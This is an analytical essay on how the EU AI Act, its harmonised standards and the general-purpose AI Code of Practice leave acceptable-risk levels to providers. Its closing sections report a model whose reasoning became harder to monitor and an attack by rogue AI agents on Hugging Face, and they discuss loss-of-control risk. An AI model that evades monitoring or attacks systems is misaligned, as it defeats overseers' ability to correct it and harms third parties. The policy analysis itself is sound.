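Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout a system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for normal use and for foreseeable misuse. It must eliminate or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. It must repeat this process as it learns how the system behaves in practice.

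Article 9 requires risk management measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who judges, or what they should compare the risk with. The provider judges first, because the duty falls on the provider, and a notified body reviews that judgement for some systems. National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can disagree later. Article 82 allows them to act even against a system that complies with the Act if it still endangers people's health, safety or rights.

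A hypothetical program screens job applications. Among 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women, it wrongly rejects 50 men and 80 women. The provider collects better data and retrains the program, which now wrongly rejects 50 men and 60 women, but cannot find a way to close the remaining gap. One provider might consider this acceptable because human recruiters do worse. Another might refuse to sell the program because a large employer would use it on hundreds of thousands of people. Anti-discrimination law applies separately and may settle the matter in court, but both providers could say they had followed Article 9.

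Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. This stops a provider from choosing a threshold to fit the results, but the provider can still choose a lenient one at the start.

Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. On a literal reading, the provider does not have to judge whether a risk is acceptable if nobody can reasonably reduce it. At Kalkar, by contrast, the lack of a necessary precaution was a reason to refuse the licence. Article 9 could also be read more strictly, because the overall residual risk could include risks that nobody can reasonably reduce. Legislators also banned some of the worst uses outright.

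### "As far as possible" and the case for reasonableness

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 was worded more strictly and would have required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. In 2023, while the text was still under negotiation, Fraser and Bello y Villarino called this unworkable. They noted that the Commission had copied the phrase from the medical device regulation but left out the definition, which allows a manufacturer to stop when further reduction would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Without that definition, a provider could never be sure it had done enough, since one more round of testing or data collection is nearly always possible.

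Fraser and Bello y Villarino also argued that an impossible duty leads firms to stop at some arbitrary point and hide the reasons. The Commission had earlier insisted that cost must play no part in reducing the risks of medical devices, but companies still considered it, and some consultants advised clients to put any economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, which introduced reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits. A provider would then have to explain why a further precaution was not worth taking, and others could examine the explanation.

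The argument from honesty is persuasive, but the remedy lets the provider weigh precautions when it has a financial interest in the answer. The provider pays for them, and the job applicant suffers if they are missing. The medical device dispute had already exposed this weakness. Fraser and Bello y Villarino draw on negligence law, where a judge with no stake in the case decides after the harm whether the precautions were reasonable. But a rejected applicant seldom knows that software made a mistake, so few such cases would reach a judge. The two lawyers saw part of this problem and argued that regulators and affected groups should help judge what is acceptable, because such judgements unavoidably involve values.

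The final Article 9 is a compromise that gives neither side what it wanted. The duty to reduce risks by design changed from "as far as possible" to "as far as technically feasible", which still leaves out cost. But the article covers only risks that can reasonably be reduced. A provider can therefore cite cost to argue that it cannot reasonably reduce a risk, but if the risk is covered, the provider must make every technically feasible reduction by design. A provider that wants to leave out an expensive safeguard will probably argue that the risk is not covered.

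Parliament had also wanted the residual risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable and providers to share their reasoned judgements with the organisations using the system, but Article 9 includes neither requirement. The preamble still says that providers should document and explain their choices and, when relevant, involve experts and outside stakeholders, but a preamble creates no duty. The legislators kept much of the strict wording that Fraser and Bello y Villarino had criticised, and dropped the openness that both had hoped to get in exchange for relaxing it.

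### The two standardisation requests

The Commission sent its first request for standards, M/593, to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. Parliament had not yet adopted its amendments, so the committee began by writing standards for a draft. In 2025 the Commission replaced M/593 with a second request, M/613, which followed the adopted text. In it, the Commission recalls that systems meeting the cited standards will be presumed to conform with Articles 9 to 15, to the extent that the standards cover those articles. The work also includes standards on the provider's quality management system and on conformity assessment.

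JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is drafting the standards. Slides in the Council of the EU's *Complying with AI Act requirements* (2025) list the committee's foundational standards, including a framework for trustworthy AI and standards on risk management, quality management and cybersecurity. According to a fact sheet on Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality website, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. The number published is a poor measure of progress on the Act, because it includes documents such as a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

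The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard that could have served as a shortcut, and found it unsuitable. The standard, published in 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the Commission explained that the standard and the Act are based on fundamentally different ideas of risk and have different overall aims. International management standards commonly treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, which can include its reputation and profits, whereas the Act addresses harm to other people. For example, a bank whose credit software wrongly refuses thousands of loans may face little risk itself, even though the applicants are harmed.

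JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286, a European standard on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard published in support of the Act. The standard applies to providers in every sector and covers how they define, implement and maintain their quality management system. The Commission cited it in an implementing decision, and according to Digital Policy Alert it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026.

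The standard that supports Article 17 of the Act covers the provider's organisation. Article 17 requires written procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reporting and similar tasks. Such procedures can prevent careless mistakes, and an inspector can check whether they exist. But a well-organised company can still sell a program that rejects too many qualified women, because good procedures do not set an acceptable limit for such rejections.

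The risk management standard, prEN 18228, might have determined it. JTC 21 sent the draft out for public enquiry in May 2026, almost fifteen months after the due date of 12 February 2025 given in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management* (2026). The entry lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. The accuracy standard, prEN 18229-2, was still in preparation when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote in 2026.

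### Delays and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744

In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and its research centre read all the draft standards for the Act. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each was supposed to cover (European Commission). By then the committee had been at work for more than three years. The changing legal text explains only part of the delay. The committee probably had trouble deciding how detailed the requirements should be because it had not been told what they must guarantee.

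Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications when suitable standards are missing. Doing so would have let a public body make the decision about residual risk. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no such plans, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime, it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance may help a provider, but it is not binding and gives no presumption of conformity.

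The EU moved the deadlines. Most duties for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed linking their start to the availability of standards and common specifications, with 2 December 2027 as the latest possible date. A transition period would have begun once the standards were in place, so the pace of a private committee would have helped decide when legal protections for the public took effect.

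Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The duties for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). That is a delay of 16 months, and products under Annex I get a delay of 12 months, until August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act. The regulation's preamble attributes a heavier burden than expected to late standards and to late arrangements in the member states for supervising and assessing AI systems.

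This was a kind of test of the 1985 rule that authorities must be able to apply essential requirements without standards. If providers and inspectors could work from Articles 9 to 15 alone, missing standards would have been only an inconvenience, but the legislators evidently did not think they could. Member states were late too, and companies always want standards because following them is cheaper, but neither fact explains why the Commission wanted to make the starting date depend on the standards in particular.

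The new timetable is still tight for risk management. EN 18286 was cited about three months after adoption. If prEN 18228 comes out at the end of March 2027 and is cited as quickly, providers will have a cited standard about five months before their duties begin. If citation takes 1.2 years, the recent average for all harmonised standards, it would come in mid-2028, about half a year after the duties begin.

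The amending regulation also changed who falls under the full set of requirements. It moved machinery to a part of Annex I to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the same independent website, the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation through delegated acts. The amending regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI in a product now performs a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant purely for convenience or efficiency does not count. The provider's description of its system therefore helps determine whether Article 9 applies.

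The legislators decided one matter themselves by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A general image generator falls under the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, so somebody still has to decide how much reduction is sufficient.

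### What the draft risk management standard leaves open

The first section of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". According to the introduction, the provider reduces the risks and evaluates whether those that remain are acceptable, taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art. The medical device standard ISO 14971 divides these responsibilities in the same way.

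The draft covers in detail how the provider should reach its answer. Management must adopt a policy for establishing the criteria. Separate clauses cover the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. Other parts deal with identifying hazards, testing, and the order in which providers should apply protective measures. One annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, and another the evidence behind the criteria. Both annexes are informative, which in a standard means they contain advice but no requirements.

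A good process can still affect the outcome. The provider of the recruitment program would have to write down how large a difference between men and women it accepts, and support the figure with evidence. A company that would otherwise tolerate a large gap may hesitate to record it in a document that an authority can request. An authority could also reject criteria that lacked evidence. These safeguards don't help much when a provider carefully documents a lenient criterion.

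JTC 21 had a good reason not to set numbers, because the standard has to cover exam software, border checks and the control of power grids, and no single figure could fit them all. ISO set no figure for medical devices for the same reason. This is a weaker argument for having no figures in any standard. Standards for particular types of machine can change the general safety distances, and in principle a standard for recruitment software could limit the difference in error rates between groups.

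The checklist that the Commission will use to assess harmonised standards may discourage this. It was drawn up for the consultants who normally assess standards. According to the Commission, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and it should avoid interpreting the legal requirements. A committee can hardly do both for Article 9, because it would have to interpret the law to say how much risk is acceptable, and otherwise each provider would be left to choose. Under the checklist, requirements should also concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources, which is a poor fit for standards on how a provider manages quality and risk.

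The presumption of conformity makes the gap more serious. If the Commission cites the standard in its present form for the whole of Article 9, a provider that follows the process will be presumed to have an acceptable residual risk because it judged the risk acceptable by its own criteria. An inspector can check a factory fence by measuring its distance from the saw and comparing it with a table. For the recruitment program, the inspector can check that the provider set a criterion and met it, but would have no figure in the law or the standard to support an argument that the criterion was wrong.

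The Commission could prevent this. It could raise the same objection that it raised against ISO 14971 in 2010, because the final Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible, whatever threshold they have set. It could also cite the standard with a restriction, as it did with EN 18031, but that would not supply the missing level.

### Accuracy as a choice between errors

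The accuracy requirement has the same gap. To developers, accuracy usually means the share of correct answers. In its standardisation request, the Commission uses the word more broadly, to mean a system's ability to do the task it was designed for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show why the usual measure is not enough with the example of an app for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, whose makers claim 99.8 per cent accuracy. Since melanoma is rare, an app that always answered "no cancer" could score about as well.

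Suppose that 100,000 people use such an app and 200 of them have melanoma. An app that always gives a negative result is right 99,800 times and misses every cancer. A second app finds 180 of the cancers but also sends 5,000 healthy people to a doctor. It is clearly more useful, although its accuracy is only about 95 per cent. With a more sensitive setting, it finds 190 cancers but sends 12,000 healthy people to a doctor, and its accuracy falls to 88 per cent. Choosing between the two settings means deciding how to weigh the harm to ten people whose cancers would be missed against the harm to 7,000 people who would have needless appointments.

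The study identifies four points at which developers make such decisions. They choose which performance measures to use. They decide how to balance these measures against each other, for example missed cancers against false alarms. They choose the test data, which matters because an app that does well on pale skin may do badly on dark skin. Finally, they set the threshold at which the result is good enough. Each choice requires technical expertise and also distributes risk between people.

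Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to explain how to select, measure and document levels of accuracy, but to leave the main choices to providers and ultimately to the authorities that enforce the law. They expect this because scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses, and because European standards usually avoid hard questions about values. JTC 21 is also working on technical reports about computer vision and language tasks, but the researchers doubt that these will go further. The Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, but it is uncertain whether anyone is developing them.

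The point about avoiding questions of value is too general. The committee behind EN ISO 13857 made a value choice when it decided that fences need not protect the 5 per cent of people with the longest reach. It had measurements of human bodies, long practical experience, and one kind of injury to prevent. JTC 21 has much less evidence and experience to draw on, and a wrong decision about a loan or a job causes no visible injury.

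The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021 that the real rule-making under the Act would take place in standardisation. This has turned out half right. The standards will probably determine which tests providers run, which records they keep and in what order they consider safeguards. But the legislators did not decide how much risk may remain, and the committee's draft leaves that decision to the provider. This goes further than Röhling's 1972 warning, which was about standards bodies rather than each company deciding for itself.

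### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that civil society made up only 9 per cent of JTC 21's members. It objected that a private body was making public policy, and that standards were for the first time being used to implement requirements on fundamental rights (Euronews). By contrast, the European Commission cited to the Ombudsman a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

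Both figures can be right. The larger one counts three other groups along with civil society, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients in the industry. The Commission concedes that it holds no official statistics. The committee's internal platform shows even Commission officials only which national standards body appointed an expert, not who employs the expert, so outsiders cannot check either number.

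Headcounts are only a rough guide to influence. All four EU-funded groups that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment follow JTC 21's work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. The consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The environmental group seems mostly to observe. On average, the EU pays ANEC €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000 for all their standards work, not just AI (European Commission). That money has to cover thousands of standards, while a large technology company can assign several people to JTC 21 alone. Small firms also sell AI systems, so having their representative as chair does not give the public control of the standard on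 acceptable risk.

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office, the department that supervises the Act. They explain the law and comment on drafts but have no vote. The European Commission says that its power over the technical content ends once a standard has been properly developed and matches the legal requirements. This division of work is sensible for most products, but for high-risk AI systems the legal requirement is that somebody judges the risk acceptable, and almost any technical content could match that.

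### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk management. In July, still without a reply, it complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission had not made the standard-setting process transparent, inclusive or accountable. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and that the people who write them should be subject to the rules on balanced membership, conflicts of interest and publication that apply to the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission answered the request in late August, saying it did not have the documents, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September.

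The Commission rejected the comparison with its expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that such a rule would exclude every company that sells AI systems, along with technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a fair objection to that rule, but not to publishing who employs the experts, which would not exclude anyone. The Commission's only comment on publication was that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model would have to be assessed. The two organisations' code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else took part, or for whom, without consent.

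The Court of Justice had ordered access to cited standards because of their legal effects. The European Commission also argued that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no such effects, so the ruling does not cover them, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In a letter of April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho wrote, however, that the Court had not decided whether a public interest might also justify access to documents from the drafting stage. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

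The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still made suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more transparent. Two days later, she announced the outcome as a request to the Commission. She cannot compel the Commission to comply, and the standards bodies are outside her mandate.

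Her finding on review is reasonable as far as administration goes. Officials attend the meetings, they read every draft in 2025, and they rejected an international standard that did not fit the Act. It is less clear that they can review the level of protection, since the draft does not set one. More openness would let outsiders see who argued for leaving the level to providers and what the alternatives were, but not how much risk any particular system carries. Each provider records its criteria in its own risk management file, which authorities can demand to see but a rejected job applicant generally cannot.

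## Catastrophic AI risk under the AI Act and its Code of Practice

The standards for high-risk systems do not cover the general-purpose AI models behind most of today's AI products. Legislators regulated recruitment software by its intended use, but they could not do the same for a model that can write software, draft contracts and answer medical questions. They gave general-purpose models a separate chapter of the AI Act, with extra duties for the most capable ones. These duties concern systemic risk and are the Act's main provisions on catastrophic harm from AI. Most of the detail on how to meet them is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

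### Systemic risk and the computing threshold

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reprints the Act's definition of systemic risk, which has three parts. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the businesses and products that rely on the model.

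The definition contains no figure for deaths or damage. Recital 110 in the preamble lists risks that concerned the legislators, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. It draws particular attention to models that make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to develop, help attackers exploit software flaws, or interfere with critical infrastructure. It also covers models that copy themselves or escape human control, and events that set off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city. The recital includes disinformation and discrimination too, so systemic risk is a wider category than catastrophic risk.

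Because the definition compares a model with other models, a danger can fall outside the definition without becoming smaller. For example, two of the world's most advanced models might be the only ones that can guide an amateur through making a toxin. Three years later, fifty cheaper models might be able to do the same, while the leading models have become far more capable. More people could then get this help, but the provider of a cheaper model could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced capabilities.

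Article 51 supplies a more practical test, under which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would need about a month for that. The threshold captured all the leading models in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Computation is fairly easy to count, but it measures what went into a model, which is only a rough guide to the danger. The threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, according to a recital reproduced in *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text.

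A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission of its model, by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities (EY, 2025). The Commission decides whether the argument holds, and it can also designate a model that nobody has notified. Public officials therefore decide which models fall under the extra duties.

### A duty to mitigate without a level

Article 55 gives providers four duties. They must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

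In New Approach terms, the duty to assess and mitigate is the essential requirement for catastrophic risk. It covers risks from developing and using a model as well as from selling it. Most product law applies once a product goes on the market, which is early enough for a toy or a lift, but a model that escapes its developer's control could do harm before it reaches the market.

Article 55 is weaker than the rules for high-risk systems in another respect. Article 9 requires somebody to judge the residual risk acceptable, whereas Article 55 does not mention residual risk. A provider that reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would have mitigated the risk, but Article 55 does not specify whether that would be enough.

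The second paragraph of Article 55 applies the 1985 approach to standards. A provider that complies with a European harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the duties the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, the provider may rely on a code of practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, reproduces this wording on its website about the Act. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, according to another online copy of the article.

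No harmonised standard for these duties exists, and as of early December 2026 the European Commission does not appear to have requested one. It lists ten areas in which it has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards under the Act, and all ten concern high-risk systems and their providers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code in practice first. He expected that this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030, by which time technology might have made the planned standards less relevant.

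Until then, a company that follows the Code is in a weaker legal position than a toymaker that follows a cited standard. The European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as "unique to harmonised standards", and Samwald and colleagues write that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. This benefits the public because the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can question a provider's view of acceptable risk without first rebutting a legal presumption in the provider's favour.

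### How a signatory decides whether to proceed

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code, not legislators or a standards committee. The three chairs and six vice-chairs responsible for its chapter on safety and security worked through several drafts in nine months, with comments from providers, civil society and other specialists. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

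Signing the Code is voluntary. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, reported that Meta declined because it feared the Code would harm AI innovation in Europe, and that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Article 55 of the AI Act binds them all, whether or not they signed.

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will manage systemic risk. It must complete the framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. It then takes each model through a multi-step procedure.

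**Identifying risks.** Every signatory must examine four risks: a model helping to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents; a model helping with large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers; and loss of control. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and consider features such as how fast the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it.

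To analyse a risk, the signatory tests the model, works out how it could lead to harm, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical". Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than an accepted model or the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

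For each of the four named risks, the signatory defines risk tiers, which must be measurable and refer to what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. A signatory whose model reaches the highest tier therefore has to add another, and the Code sets no tier at which every signatory must stop.

The signatory writes acceptance criteria that explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must justify this approach and describe in general terms which safeguards each tier requires. For risks other than the four specified ones, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

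The signatory must add a safety margin in case its tests missed part of what the model can do, the model improves after testing, or someone gets around the safeguards. The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code does not specify its size.

The signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce the risks, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access, and then repeat the assessment. If the model is already on the market, the signatory may have to withdraw it.

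Whether a company releases a model can depend on the tier and the safety margin it chooses, as an invented case shows. A company gives a written test on handling dangerous viruses to people without laboratory training, who may use its new model. It has set a tier at an average score of 40 per cent, above which it would need much stronger safeguards. The testers score 28 per cent. The company adds a quarter to that score to allow for weaknesses in the test, arrives at 35 per cent, and releases the model. A more cautious rival with the same model, tier and result adds a half, arrives at 42 per cent, and holds the model back until it has better safeguards. Another rival with the same result has set its tier at 60 per cent, so it could release the model with either margin.

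All three could give reasons for their choices. The margin serves the same purpose as in the design of an air tank, but engineers know roughly at what pressure a tank bursts. Nobody has comparable data on how test scores relate to real attacks, so the company has to estimate both how far its model is from the danger and how far away it should stay.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It thinks that they at least cannot adjust their tolerance shortly before a release, because they must define their criteria in advance. This is only partly true, because a signatory may update its framework if it records what it changed and why, gives the AI Office the new version within five business days, and keeps the framework up to the state of the art. A company under pressure to release could therefore still loosen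 a criterion, but it would have to explain the change to the AI Office.

The Code indirectly sets one level of accepted risk. A signatory may treat a model as a "safe reference model" if it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, as long as the signatory knows enough about the model and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. New models that are no more capable and raise no new dangers then get lighter treatment. The baseline is therefore whatever companies had already released, although nobody had put those models through the acceptance procedure.

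### State of the art at the forefront of research

The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what providers of these models accept at a given time as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk.

This definition is much stricter than the "consolidated findings" of EN 45020 in ordinary product law, or the "generally acknowledged" state of the art that applies to high-risk AI systems. A provider of a general-purpose model cannot rely on what most of the industry does, because the definition requires more than accepted practice. It comes closest to the strictest of the three Kalkar formulas.

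The Code sets a clearer standard for assessing risks than for reducing them. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to test a model, bring out its full capabilities, work out how harm could occur and estimate the risk. Their safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines to include best practice as well as more advanced methods. According to the chapter's introduction, however, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, which narrows the difference.

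Under the Code, a signatory that has done everything current technology allows still may not proceed if the remaining risk is unacceptable, whereas the Machinery Directive excuses a shortfall that the state of the art makes unavoidable. The Code's rule resembles the Kalkar rule, except that in Kalkar a public authority decided whether the precautions were enough. Under the Code, the signatory initially decides this itself and can proceed without a licence.

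Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to determine where the forefront is, how to resolve competing claims, or when new evidence should raise expectations. They argue that the answer should come from scientific debate among a wide group of experts, not from providers' practice alone. Under their proposed tests, a measure must be technically feasible, effective enough to justify the burden, and possible for outsiders to check.

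Their first point is important because so few companies build these models. If a dozen providers all used a weak test, it would count as best practice, and only people outside the companies could show that something better existed. The proposed tests would soften the definition, though, because requiring a measure to be feasible and worth its burden comes close to the second Kalkar formula. The word "burden" would also reopen the argument that medical device manufacturers had with the Commission about cost. Some softening is reasonable because the newest methods are also the least tried, and a company that adopted every new one could end up relying on tests that later turned out not to work.

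### What the Code fixes and what the provider chooses

| Subject | Fixed by the Code | Left to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four risks that every signatory must examine | Which further risks are systemic |
| Tiers | Measurable, defined by capabilities, with at least one not yet reached | The capability that marks each tier |
| Acceptance criteria | Written and justified, for each risk and for the overall risk | How much risk is acceptable |
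| Safety margin | Allows for weak tests, later improvements and failing safeguards | Its size |
| Protection against theft | Must withstand at least a defined group of attackers, as well as insiders | Which stronger attackers to expect |
| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions | Which qualified evaluators to use |
| Decision | No proceeding while the risk is unacceptable | Whether the risk is acceptable |

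The Code of Practice gives numbers for some subjects. The attackers in the fifth row have roughly the skill of ten experienced professionals working for several months, with a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. An engineer can design defences against such attackers, and an auditor can check the result. The Code does not specify in similar detail what probability of a biological attack is acceptable, or how many deaths would make a small probability unacceptable.

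The provider must explain its decision in a Model Report for the AI Office. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report also describes how the provider reached its decision and whether outsiders influenced it. This is more than a machine manufacturer has to hand over before a sale. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

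### From Article 55 to OpenAI's limit

OpenAI signed the Code and publishes its own Preparedness Framework. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, was current that November, according to a comparison of company policies with the Code by the Future of Life Institute (2025). This version predates the Code by three months, and later revisions may have changed its wording, but it shows how a company turns a general legal duty into a limit of its own.

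The law requires OpenAI to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Code turns this duty into a commitment to define risk tiers and proceed only if the risks are acceptable. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines the "severe harm" it wants to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

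Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it meaningfully helps novices, people with only a basic technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021. It may still deploy a model that reaches this threshold once it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

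Those two words set the limit. The thresholds are fairly concrete, and an outside biologist could argue about whether a model had reached one. But the word "sufficiently" leaves open whether the acceptable remaining chance of thousands of deaths is one in a thousand a year or one in a million. Marburger thought only a value judgement could settle that kind of difference. Under the framework, OpenAI's own leadership makes this judgement. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept the residual risk, and a board committee oversees the process.

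OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This has some logic, because an additional dangerous model adds less risk when a similar one is already available. But the total risk to the public has already gone up by then, and such a clause lets the least careful company influence how careful the others are.

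The April 2025 version also did not fully match the Code, because OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in this framework. Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four risks, and the Code requires tiers for it. In late July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin to enforce the rules, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code.

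In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) examined one such judgement in the system card, or safety report, for a later model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, which made some tests of its abilities hard to interpret, because a model that refuses a task may or may not be able to do it. OpenAI cautiously counted refusals as successes, which risked overestimating the danger. Another company could have counted them as failures and reported a model that looked safer.

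In the second, less reassuring example from the same card, OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relied mainly on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend), and said it would not accept any further loss of this kind. OpenAI therefore set the limit just beyond the model it had decided to release. That limit may be defensible, but setting it after the test result looks like the practice that criteria fixed in advance were supposed to prevent.

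### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Martino Lena explains that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

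The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler draws on his experience representing model providers and writes that he had found the Office very cooperative during the first year. It now expects companies to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, drafted the necessary documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

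After several safety incidents, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more pointed questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor, the problem OpenAI had described in its system card. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, cited an attack by rogue OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and warned that such incidents were likely to recur.

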